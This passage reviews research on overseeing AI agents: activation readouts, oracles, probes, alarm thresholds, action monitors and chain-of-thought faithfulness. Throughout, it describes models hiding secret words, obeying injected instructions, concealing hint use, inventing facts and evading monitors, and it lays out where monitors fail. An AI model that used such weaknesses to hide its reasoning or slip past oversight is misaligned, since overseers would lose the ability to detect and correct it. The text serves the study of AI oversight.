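The larger obstacle to routine oversight is the amount of computation required. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so measuring one transcript takes about 25,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, which rules out complete coverage of many agent runs. Training also requires a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

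A company might also train a model further before running it, and training a new autoencoder for every version would cost more than most audits. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of verbalizers on twelve altered models, each trained to hint at a secret word but never say it. Although the verbalizers had been trained only on the original models, the secret word appeared in their explanations at 14% to 27% of positions. An overseer who read a few dozen explanations would have a good chance of seeing the word, but she would also need to recognise it as the secret.

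*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test that is closer to everyday agent work. The researchers gave Qwen clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken. They kept the cases where Qwen invented a fact or status without admitting it, then searched the autoencoder's explanations for signs that Qwen knew it was inventing information, such as "mock license records". The results varied so much between training runs that the researchers do not use this test to compare autoencoders. An overseer would want this kind of warning, but there is little evidence yet of how reliably an autoencoder would provide it.

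### Asking questions about an activation

A natural language autoencoder describes whatever helps to rebuild the activation, which may not include what the overseer wants to know. She can instead use an activation oracle, a language model that takes activations and a question, such as "Is the model hiding anything?", and answers in words.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some questions were about the instructions a model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment was positive. The largest group required the oracle to predict the words just before or after the activations. Training took 10 processor-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters, much less than for a natural language autoencoder.

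Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that withhold information. On models that hint at a hidden word, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. On models that follow a coded instruction without revealing it, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier method 52%. On three of four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat every alternative, including methods that only prompt the model. The researchers warn that the oracles often guess wrong and answer even when their confidence is low.

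That weakness proved serious in more realistic use. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested the released oracles on Qwen models reasoning through problems. A language model classified 49.4% of the answers as too vague or generic to be informative. Others were badly wrong. When a model was working on a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle described it as considering the number of eggs laid by two hens.

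A correct answer can also mislead, because an oracle trained to recover nearby words can repeat them without detecting anything else about the model's state. To control for this, Jakkli and colleagues paired complete maths or logic problems with problems that lacked a necessary fact. They inserted the same neutral phrase into the model's reasoning in both cases, so the nearby words were identical. When asked whether information was missing, the oracle gave the same answer for both problems in 53 of 54 pairs. It also scored only slightly above chance at detecting when a user's stated preference had swayed the model's answer.

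The oracle had some successes. When the researchers steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle mentioned the sea and adventure before the change was visible in the text. Given four possible reasons for a change in the model's reasoning, it chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that was given only the text. But there were only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers.

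Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report modest reductions in vagueness and invented details after training on text from the model under study and on questions that cannot be answered from nearby words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see a remaining disadvantage in asking a question, which is that it can suggest an answer. If an overseer asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may answer "yes" only because that is plausible. An explanation that mentions Russian without prompting is stronger evidence.

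### Answers that an overseer can trace to concepts

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) combines an oracle with a concept bottleneck. An encoder reduces the activation at each token to 16 active concepts out of 32,768, and a decoder answers questions from those concepts alone. The encoder never receives the question, so it cannot tailor its choice of concepts to a particular answer. If an answer surprises an overseer, she can inspect the concepts the decoder was given.

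The researchers trained both parts by having the decoder predict the next words of ordinary web text from the concepts active in the preceding words. They then trained the decoder to answer questions about what a model assumes about its user. A separate automated process named each concept based on the passages in which it was most active.

In one test, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, received the answer to a hard question about prime numbers as a "top-secret shortcut". When it was asked directly, its replies tended to credit a clever trick of its own. The decoder's output revealed the hint far more often. But the best results came from a version that bypassed the concept list, which is the part that lets an overseer trace the answer. On one kind of jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into giving dangerous instructions, bypassing the list more than tripled the rate at which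 the decoder correctly identified what the model was about to do.

Tracing the decoder's answer to the concepts behind it also requires care. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder cited legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts included legal contexts. Huang and colleagues consider this independent support for the decoder's answer. But the description also mentions full stops and references to future events, so the concept may be active for reasons unrelated to the law. A comparison with harmless requests would help settle this.

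Their other example is more convincing. Llama sometimes ranks 9.11 above 9.9, and date-related concepts were active in over 90% of such comparisons. Earlier research found that suppressing date-related parts of the network corrects the error, which is separate evidence that dates cause it.

The older tool, the sparse autoencoder, is still useful. When Huang and colleagues added a known concept to the activations, both dictionaries reliably contained at least one related entry, but the sparse autoencoder's entries were more often directly relevant.

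### Training a model to report on itself

All of these tools rely on a separate reader. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) instead describes how to train a model to answer questions about its own behaviour. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B an observer role in addition to the usual user and assistant roles. The observer shares the assistant's parameters and has access to the same internal computation, but its training rewards only accurate answers about the assistant.

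The observer first learned to predict what the assistant would do and to identify traits that hidden instructions had given it, such as talking like a pirate. The researchers ran the assistant and examined its responses to get the correct answers, so the observer could not earn reward just by sounding plausible.

A later stage added harder questions about how the assistant's behaviour would change if someone edited the prompt. These followed a method from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), in which researchers make an edit, run the model again and measure the difference. For example, renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed whether a model misstated the function's range. The observer predicts the probability of a behaviour, and its penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the measured frequency. If it predicts 70% and the behaviour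 occurs in 40% of runs, the penalty is 0.3², or 0.09.

The researchers tested the observer on detecting sycophancy, lies under pressure, cheating on coding tasks, false claims about being human or having run code, and answers influenced by the model's values. The table gives the average AUROC for each method when it had to answer without reasoning first.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
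| Same training applied to the assistant role | 0.877 |
| Training the assistant to be honest in general | 0.864 |
| A more capable model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

Two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647. This suggests that sharing the assistant's parameters helps, but it does not show that the observer reports internal states, because the observer may have learned to predict the assistant's behaviour unusually well. The observer's advantage disappeared when the methods could reason before giving a probability. It scored 0.823, and GLM-5.3, a much larger model that read only the transcript, scored 0.822.

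As a side effect, the training made asking the assistant directly much more informative, raising the AUROC from 0.776 to 0.892. The researchers don't know whether the assistant became better at reporting on itself or its behaviour became easier to detect.

These tests covered one model, asked only for yes-or-no judgments, and included just 40 examples of cheating on coding tasks. They do not show whether the observer could explain in its own words why an agent was deleting a backup. The observer and the assistant also share parameters, so a misaligned assistant might corrupt the observer. For the same reason, the researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, which could learn to evade the observer.

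## Watching activations or actions without naming concepts

An overseer who only has to decide whether to stop an agent may not need to know what it is thinking. A reliable warning score or a record of the command the agent is about to run would be enough. Nobody would then have to establish that the model's concept of "backup" matches a person's.

### How a linear probe works

The simplest probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

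score = sigmoid(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here, *h* is the activation, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The sigmoid of a number *z* is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is close to 0 when *z* is large and negative and close to 1 when *z* is large and positive. Suppose an activation has two numbers, 0.5 and 2.0, the weights are −1.0 and 1.5, and *b* is −1.0. The total is −0.5 + 3.0 − 1.0 = 1.5, and the score is the sigmoid of 1.5, which is about 0.82.

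To train the probe, developers collect texts with and without the property they want to detect, run them through the model and record the activations at one layer. They then adjust *w* and *b* until texts with the property score high and the others score low. The model itself does not change. The probe's trained weights also define a direction in the activations, which developers can use for steering.

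The overseer sees only how strongly the chosen property registers, and none of the ideas that led to it.

A conversation has many tokens, so the probe has to combine many activations into a single score. It can score each token, then average those scores or keep only the highest. An attention probe learns two lists of weights, one to score each token and another to set how much that score counts toward the result.

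### A cheap first filter

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, make the case for probes mainly on cost.

Researchers trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. The probes used activations from Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters.

Each activation in that model has 8,192 numbers, so an attention probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate language model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations to read the same token, roughly a million times as many. The comparison assumes the activations already exist because the model is running. It also assumes the overseer can access them, and a company renting a model from another company usually can't.

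For training data, McKenzie and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write pairs of similar situations, one high-stakes and one not, and then messages that people in those situations might send. They discarded texts in which a single word, such as "minor", revealed the stakes. They tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes, mental-health posts and conversations with tool use.

The attention probe's average AUROC was 0.916. Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to classify the same conversations, scored 0.877, and the prompted 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.929. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is good enough to work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

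They recommend probes as a first filter, where a false alarm only leads to some extra computation. In one test, they sent the 40% of conversations with the most uncertain probe scores to a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter monitor and averaged the two scores. This worked about as well as running the monitor on every conversation. The combination often did better than either the probe or the monitor alone, which suggests that probes and language models make different mistakes. OpenAI's August monitoring system used a similar order.

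Individual words caused some of the probe's mistakes. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed "emergency". It could also misclassify prompts in favour of "responsible money laundering" as low-stakes. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where a probe will run improved it considerably, so developers can fix some of these errors once they know about them.

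GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe may partly have learned how that model applies the label "high-stakes". People who checked samples of the labels mostly agreed with them. More fundamentally, developers have to decide in advance what to look for, so they won't have a probe for a risk that nobody thought of.

An overseer should also be careful about reading a score as a probability. If a probe is calibrated, about 70% of the cases it scores at 0.7 have the property. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes usually underestimated the stakes and were especially poorly calibrated on the mental-health data. In the storage example, a score of 0.91 therefore doesn't mean a 91% chance that the deletion is destructive.

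The overseer can use that score to hold the command, stop the run or run a more compute-intensive monitor. She can't dispute the score, because it comes without a reason. The probe may have responded to the loss of the only backup, or just to the word "permanent". An attention probe's weights give a useful clue by showing which words counted most, but they don't explain why those words suggested that the deletion was dangerous.

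### When good scores make poor alarms

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, by Xueping Gao of Alibaba Cloud, tests how well probe scores work as alarms in four settings. The first uses high-stakes inputs from Models Under Pressure, the code release by McKenzie and colleagues. In the second, a probe predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request.

The other two involve agents. In AgentDojo, an agent reads a tool result in which an attacker has hidden an instruction, and the probe predicts whether the agent will carry it out. In ST-WebAgentBench, the probe predicts whether an agent using customer-management software in a browser will fail its task.

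Gao set each threshold using separate harmless cases, aiming for 95% confidence that the false-positive rate would stay below 5% or 10%. The table shows the results for monitors that used only activations.

| What the probe predicts | AUROC | Detected at the 5% limit | Detected at the 10% limit | Actual false-positive rate at the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes input | 0.945 | 50.0% | 64.6% | 2.0% |
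| Refusal | 0.934 | 71.9% | 77.8% | 8.7% |
| Obeying a hidden instruction, from the last token | 0.803 | 5.3% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| Obeying a hidden instruction, from the average of all tokens | 0.922 | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
| Failing a browser task | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

In the fourth row, the probe had an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed a hidden instruction. The AUROC in that row is calculated on single attempts, whereas the detection rates cover whole cases with up to ten attempts each. This mismatch is only part of the problem. A few harmless cases with very high scores can also force the threshold above nearly all the bad ones while barely affecting the AUROC.

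Repeated checks make false alarms more common. If each check of a harmless task has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task is 23% for five checks, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Real checks within one task are rarely independent, so the true figure may be lower or higher, but it can't be lower than 5%. A developer who sets a limit per check may therefore interrupt far more tasks than intended.

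The browser setting had too few harmless cases to set a threshold. A developer who sets the threshold at the highest score among her harmless cases needs at least 59 independent cases to be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is at most 5%, or 29 for a 10% limit. If a threshold's true false-positive rate is 5%, the chance that 59 such cases all stay below it is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Gao had only 23 cases, so no threshold was set and the monitor never raised an alarm. Counting that as a false-positive rate of zero would have wrongly suggested that the monitor had succeeded.

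In AgentDojo, the threshold meant to keep false alarms below 10% produced a rate of 18.7%. Gao calculates that a result at least this bad would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The distributions evidently differed, even though the agent and the threshold were the same. A company that gives its agent a new kind of task could have the same problem.

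None of the monitors met Gao's requirement of detecting at least 80% of bad cases at both limits. This doesn't show that probes generally fail, because both agent experiments used one small model and one of its layers, and AgentDojo had slightly fewer bad cases than planned. Counting ten attempts as one case also gives a harmless task more chances to trigger an alarm than a single run would. Adding activations to a text-only monitor raised detection at the 5% limit from 37.8% to 64.2% in the first setting and from 61.3% to 71.9% in the second, but didn't help in AgentDojo.

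Gao also questions the idea that activations contain secret information. A model computes its activations from its input by a fixed calculation, so someone with the same input, the model's parameters and unlimited computing power could work out everything the activations contain. In practice, a probe can find in milliseconds what a text monitor would miss or take much longer to find, and sometimes the overseer can't see all of the model's input. But a high probe score, or a word list or sentence decoded from the activations, isn't in itself evidence of a hidden intention.

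### Checking what the agent does

The other way to avoid naming concepts is to ignore the model's internals and watch its actions. To delete a folder, an agent has to issue a command, which the surrounding software can log, check against a rule and refuse to run. This works whether the agent made a mistake or meant to cause damage, and whether or not its written reasoning was truthful. It also works for a company that rents its model and has no access to activations.

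The rule still has to detect the action. A ban on the "delete" command won't stop an agent that puts the deletion inside a script called "tidy-up". Removing the agent's permission to delete anything in the archive is safer, because it doesn't depend on how the agent phrases the request.

Actions also come late in the process. Data & Society (2026), a study of agent oversight in a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes auditing after the event from monitoring during the work. Agents are fast and can act across many systems at once, so a small mistake can spread quickly. Having someone check each command before it runs can prevent a single bad deletion, but it helps less when the harm comes from many steps that each look reasonable.

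*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns that a person who reads every command may also miss the important one among hundreds. Better displays don't necessarily fix this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three user studies of how people check an agent's work. A new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

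### Explanations tied to outside criteria

An overseer who watches only actions can still ask for reasons. Zhu, Lu, Ding and colleagues argue in *AI and Ethics* that those reasons should refer to published criteria and expert knowledge rather than to the model's inner workings. They call this external reasoning faithfulness, and consider it sufficient for meaningful oversight and often preferable to internal transparency. In their framework, the AI carries out the task, and people can still verify, redirect or replace its work.

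safeaipro's *AI human oversight*, a blog post about an earlier version of the proposal, illustrates it with a chess program. Nobody could judge a move by reading every calculation behind it. But if the program says that the move controls the centre and puts pressure on a knight, a chess player can look at the board and decide whether that is true.

The proposal relies on answers being easier to check than to find. Finding a good way to cut the storage bill takes a long time, but checking whether a second copy of a folder exists takes only a moment. The company could require the agent to cite a rule, such as "delete only what has a verified copy elsewhere", and show where the copy is. The overseer could then check the copy herself without trusting the agent's account of its thinking.

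A reason can meet the criteria without being the one that caused the action. This weakness matters little if the copy exists and the rule covers everything that could go wrong. It matters more when the criteria are vague, or when the overseer wants to predict what the agent will do in a case the rules don't cover. Checking an answer can also be harder than producing it. As safeaipro notes, an AI may produce an answer in seconds that takes a person hours to verify.

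### Monitoring the pattern of a programming agent's actions

Rules can also cover the order of an agent's actions. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) presents LivePlan, which monitors agents as they fix reported software bugs. It sorts each step into a phase, such as finding the bug, reproducing it, editing the code or testing the fix, and keeps a graph of the steps so far.

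When the agent proposes a step, LivePlan adds it provisionally to this record and checks for ten warning patterns before the step runs. It blocks the step if it finds any of five patterns, which include editing code before finding the bug, submitting a fix without testing it and repeating steps without making progress. For the other five, such as spending more than about seven steps in a row on one phase, it lets the step run but gives the agent advice. After five blocks in a row, LivePlan lets the next step through so that the agent doesn't get stuck.

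The rules only decide whether something is wrong. The advice comes from a prewritten message or from a stronger language model, if at least five steps have passed since that model last contributed. Liu and colleagues separate the two jobs because a model that has to both diagnose and correct a run tends to find a problem even when there isn't one. On Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software issues, they compared LivePlan with a version that consulted the same advisor every five steps.

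| Agent's model | Solved without help | Solved with advice every five steps | Solved with LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

Across the three models, agents given advice every five steps failed 44 tasks that they had solved without help. With LivePlan they failed 11 such tasks, some because of chance differences between runs. The rule checks took a few milliseconds, and the advisor cost between 1 and 6 cents per task. Part of the improvement over working without help must come from the stronger advisor, but the comparison with advice every five steps shows that timing mattered too.

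In one run without LivePlan, an agent kept writing test scripts that didn't work and gave up at step 55. In the run with LivePlan, the monitor detected the prolonged testing at step 22 and the advisor suggested returning to the main code, neither of which required knowing what the agent believed about the bug. The agent submitted a correct fix at step 33.

LivePlan would be hard to use as an alarm for people, though, because it called the advisor in 83% to 94% of runs on these tasks. That rate is acceptable when an intervention costs a few cents and usually does no harm, but not when each one interrupts a person. The patterns also identify disorganised work, and dangerous work can be well organised. An agent that found the unused folder, confirmed its size, deleted it and checked the new bill would have followed an orderly plan.

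## Whether the concepts an overseer reads are the ones that drive behaviour

A readout can describe the world correctly but misrepresent what drove the agent's behaviour. If "backup" appears in the storage agent's readout, the folder is probably a backup, but the agent may have deleted it for reasons unrelated to that concept. An overseer therefore can't judge whether a readout is faithful by whether it sounds sensible.

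The standard test is to change the supposed cause, leave everything else alone and see whether the behaviour changes. Changing a concept in the readout, as in the swap of "spider" for "ant", can show that a reported reason plays no part in the behaviour. To find reasons that the readout leaves out, researchers can change an outside influence and, if the behaviour changes, check whether that influence appears in the readout.

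Suppose the storage agent deletes the folder in nine runs out of ten and gives as its reason that nobody has opened it for 90 days. Researchers change the log to show that someone opened the folder yesterday, and the deletions fall to one in ten. This is good evidence that the stated reason affects the agent's decision. Then they restore the log and remove a line from the instructions in which the finance director complains about the bill. If the deletions fall again, the agent's stated reason was true but incomplete.

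These tests have limits. If two reasons are each enough to produce the behaviour, removing one changes nothing even though it mattered. Editing a concept inside the model may also disturb the model in unrelated ways, so researchers need to compare the edit's effect with that of an equally large edit to something irrelevant. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites earlier work by Parcalabescu and Frank in which different measures of faithfulness disagreed about the same data, so a faithfulness score means little without a description of the test used.

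### Leakage: when a score carries more than its name

A concept bottleneck forces a decision to pass through named values, so those values certainly affect the decision. But they may not mean what their names suggest, because a concept's score can carry information that doesn't belong to the concept, a problem called leakage.

Imagine a storage agent whose bottleneck has a concept for "backup" but none for a folder's age. The company wants it to keep recent backups and delete old ones. Training can get around the missing concept by using two different scores:

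| Folder | Score for "backup" | Rounded to yes or no | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| This month's backup | 0.94 | Yes | Keep |
| Last year's backup | 0.62 | Yes | Delete |

Suppose an agent recognises two folders as backups but scores them 0.62 and 0.94 on the concept "backup" because they differ in age. It keeps only backups that score above 0.8, so it deletes the first folder. An overseer who sees 0.62 will read it as "probably a backup" and may conclude that the agent deleted the folder because it was unsure. A check of concept accuracy would find no problem, because both scores round to 1, the correct answer.

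*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the correct output *y* that the scores *ĉ* supply beyond the yes-or-no concepts *c*:

leakage = H(*y* | *c*) − H(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. If half the backups are recent, knowing only that a folder is a backup leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether to keep it, the same as a coin toss. The score removes that uncertainty, so the leakage among backups is one bit.

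*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) showed that graded concept scores can carry far more information than the concepts they are meant to represent, even when those concepts are irrelevant to the task. Training both parts of a bottleneck model together encourages this, because it rewards including any information in the scores that improves the output. Training the concepts first, adding unnamed slots for the extra information, and making the concepts less correlated each failed to fully prevent the problem.

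Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the model perform worse. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model gets better at classifying people as male by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". It also proposes a test that uses the concepts least related to the task. Researchers train one classifier on the true values of those concepts and another on the model's scores for them. If the scores produce much better predictions, they must contain information that the concepts don't.

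The simplest way to prevent leakage is to round every concept score to 0 or 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts were designed to carry no information about the correct answer. A model with graded scores was still highly accurate, which could only be due to leakage. With rounded scores, its accuracy dropped to about 0.5, as it should with uninformative concepts. Rounding would also prevent leakage in the storage example, but the agent would have to treat all backups alike and would get half of them wrong. The overseer would also no longer see doubt expressed in the scores, which is the legitimate use of grading them.

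A gentler remedy is to penalise leakage during training. The penalty in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reduced leakage about the task from 0.208 to 0.145, so more than two thirds of it remained. Another option is to split the model's decision into a series of smaller ones, each with its own concepts. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that a single layer of random, meaningless concepts can preserve everything needed for accurate classification once there are roughly as many of them as there are numbers in the model's representation of the image. In that case, good accuracy is not evidence that the concepts' names fit. With *m* smaller decisions, the model would need about *m* times as many random concepts to succeed, so meaningless concepts are less likely to go unnoticed.

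A low leakage score doesn't prove faithfulness either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage in four designs as how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value does. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, and two designs with richer concept representations scored about 0.1. The fourth, ECBM, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, which therefore have no influence on the result. The scores come from one training run per design, but more runs would not remove this problem.

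### Whether some leakage is acceptable

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses nothing else will perform badly. In his main example, models identify bird species from photographs with only 22 named concepts. A bottleneck with very little leakage was right 47.6% of the time. A hybrid model, which also had 500 unnamed numbers, was right 73.3% of the time and predicted the named concepts about as well.

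He also checked whether the hybrid used the named concepts in the same way. For each species, he compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the two models. They shared 4.31 of the five on average, almost as many as two low-leakage models trained from different random starting points (4.45). The overlap fell to 2.01 without an extra training term that rewards the model for answering correctly when every named concept has its true value.

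This is good evidence that the hybrid used its named concepts, but weaker evidence that those concepts explain its decisions, since 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The difference in accuracy also means that the two models disagreed on at least a quarter of the photographs, and the 22 concepts alone evidently couldn't produce the better answers. Espinosa Zarlenga responds that no model can fully explain its predictions when concepts are missing. That is true of explaining the correct answer, but a strict bottleneck's own answer still follows from the concepts it displays, even when that answer is wrong. An overseer needs this link to understand why an agent acted.

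Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the unnamed part holds all the task information missing from the concepts and each concept's information stays in its own slot. He has since co-written *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which proves that even when these conditions hold almost exactly, replacing a wrong concept value with the right one can make the output worse, with no upper limit on how much worse.

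Of the agents described earlier, the Atari-playing SCoBots leave almost no room for leakage because their formulas are fixed. Steerling leaves more, because its graded values, unnamed concepts and remainder can all carry extra information.

A concept can also mislead because its training labels were poor. Developers increasingly get these labels from other AI models, since experts are expensive. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) warn that bottlenecks trained on labels from vision-language models, which process images and text together, can learn concepts that don't match what people mean by the words. For example, a model might label an apple's colour as orange when a person would call it red. Their method has experts label a small part of the data, then uses similarities between images to extend those labels to the rest. The resulting concepts were more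 accurate than those based on machine labels alone, even when the experts labelled only 1% of the data. Labelling that much is affordable for images of objects, but for an agent's work, someone would first have to decide what counts as, for example, an irreversible action.

### Written reasoning that leaves out the cause

Written reasoning has no fixed list of concepts, so any influence on a model can appear in it, but some influences may be left out. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested for such omissions with hints, in an experiment that Young describes and extends. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

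When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was typically longer than reasoning that included it, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is complete. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct results raised these rates modestly at first, then stopped helping. When such training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

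Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, an apparent leak of the grading code and information the model should not have had. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size. Low rates are therefore not inevitable, and a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

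Models also acknowledged hints that worked through consistency less often (35.5%) than hints that appealed to a user's opinion (53.9%). Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An overseer may therefore see most of the influences that a model treats as suspicious but hardly any that it treats as ordinary help. The model would probably treat the finance director's complaint in the storage example as ordinary help.

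It is difficult to judge whether a passage acknowledges a hint. Three automated methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall acknowledgement rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints based on a user's opinion, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The choice of method could easily explain small differences between models, but the gap between 40% and 90% is too large for that.

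A model's thinking text also differs from what it tells the user. In a keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap. The reference appeared only in the answer in 0.5% of cases, whereas about 4% would be expected if mentions in the thinking and the answer were independent. An overseer who sees only the answers therefore misses most of the acknowledgements, and the answers contain almost none that the thinking lacks. But a keyword shows only that the text mentions the hint. A model could write "the professor prefers B, but I'll work it out myself" and then choose B because of the professor.

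Defenders of chain-of-thought monitoring can reasonably reply that following a hint takes very little thought, so a model need not write it down, and that Korbak and colleagues' argument covers only reasoning too long to fit in a single pass through the network. Baker and colleagues, whom Young also cites, argue that written reasoning can be useful to a monitor without exactly matching the model's computation, if signs of misbehaviour tend to appear in it. This supports using a chain of thought to find problems, but not to conclude that an agent has not misbehaved.

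Another reply is to compute the answer directly from the reasoning. In a method by Lyu and colleagues, a model translates a question into a program, and running the program produces the answer. This guarantees that the program faithfully shows how the answer was produced, much like the decision tree of a SCoBot. However, it doesn't show why the model translated the question as it did, and many tasks can't be written as a program. When the reasoning is ordinary text, researchers can cut it short or insert mistakes and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models and found that how much the reasoning affected the answer varied substantially from task to task. A developer who wants to rely on an agent's reasoning would therefore have to repeat the test on the kind of work the agent does.

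### False claims in decoded explanations

Natural language autoencoders turn activations into sentences that explain them. These explanations can reveal what a model's text leaves out, but they also include false details. In the experiment with the rabbit couplet, for instance, they referred to an introductory line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that was not in the prompt.

To study when this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the claims it could check against that text. Haiku then judged whether each claim was true and how specific it was. Haiku sometimes made mistakes, so the results are better evidence of general patterns than of exact rates.

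The autoencoder's claims about themes were more reliable than its claims about details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it might correctly report that the passage concerned the Joseon dynasty but then name a source the passage never mentioned, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Most of its false claims were similarly related to the text.

True claims were also more likely to recur. The researchers generated explanations for the last ten tokens of each passage and counted how often a claim about the final token had appeared at the earlier ones. Checking for recurrence helps filter out one-off errors, but not errors with a common source. If the autoencoder has learned to associate Korean records with one famous book, it may name that book at every token.

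A third check uses the reconstructor, which rebuilds the activation from the explanation. If a claim describes something in the activation, deleting it should make the reconstruction worse. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones, presumably because a wrong title, for example, can still convey the right subject. This illustrates Šekrst and Geld's objection that a sentence can identify an activation without describing it correctly. The differences were also noisy in individual passages, and the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

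With longer training, the explanations became more informative, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same and the quality of the writing declined.

All these results concern claims about the text the model was reading. An overseer cares more about claims such as "the model knows this is the only copy", which can't be checked against any text. The patterns may carry over to these claims, but nobody has shown that they do. If they do, she could put some trust in a recurring theme of backups and much less in a statement about how many copies the agent believed there were, even though the decision to stop the agent might depend on that detail. The most direct test would be to edit the claim and see whether the agent changes course, but such edits often fail.

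### GPT-6 Astra and the decline in readable reasoning

Even a readout that passes these tests can stop being faithful when developers train the model further or replace it. The clearest warning so far comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports that chain-of-thought monitorability is substantially lower than in earlier models.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra performs a task and a monitor model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answers a question about what Astra did. The question may be whether a hint or other change influenced Astra's answer, which steps Astra took, or whether its work has a certain property, such as cheating on a coding task. The score is high only if the monitor catches most of the real cases and clears most of the others.

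When the monitor could see only the task and the chain of thought, it did worse with Astra than with Sol, Astra's predecessor, at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote less. Its reasoning often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed, and was empty or nearly empty more often than Sol's. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of similar length.

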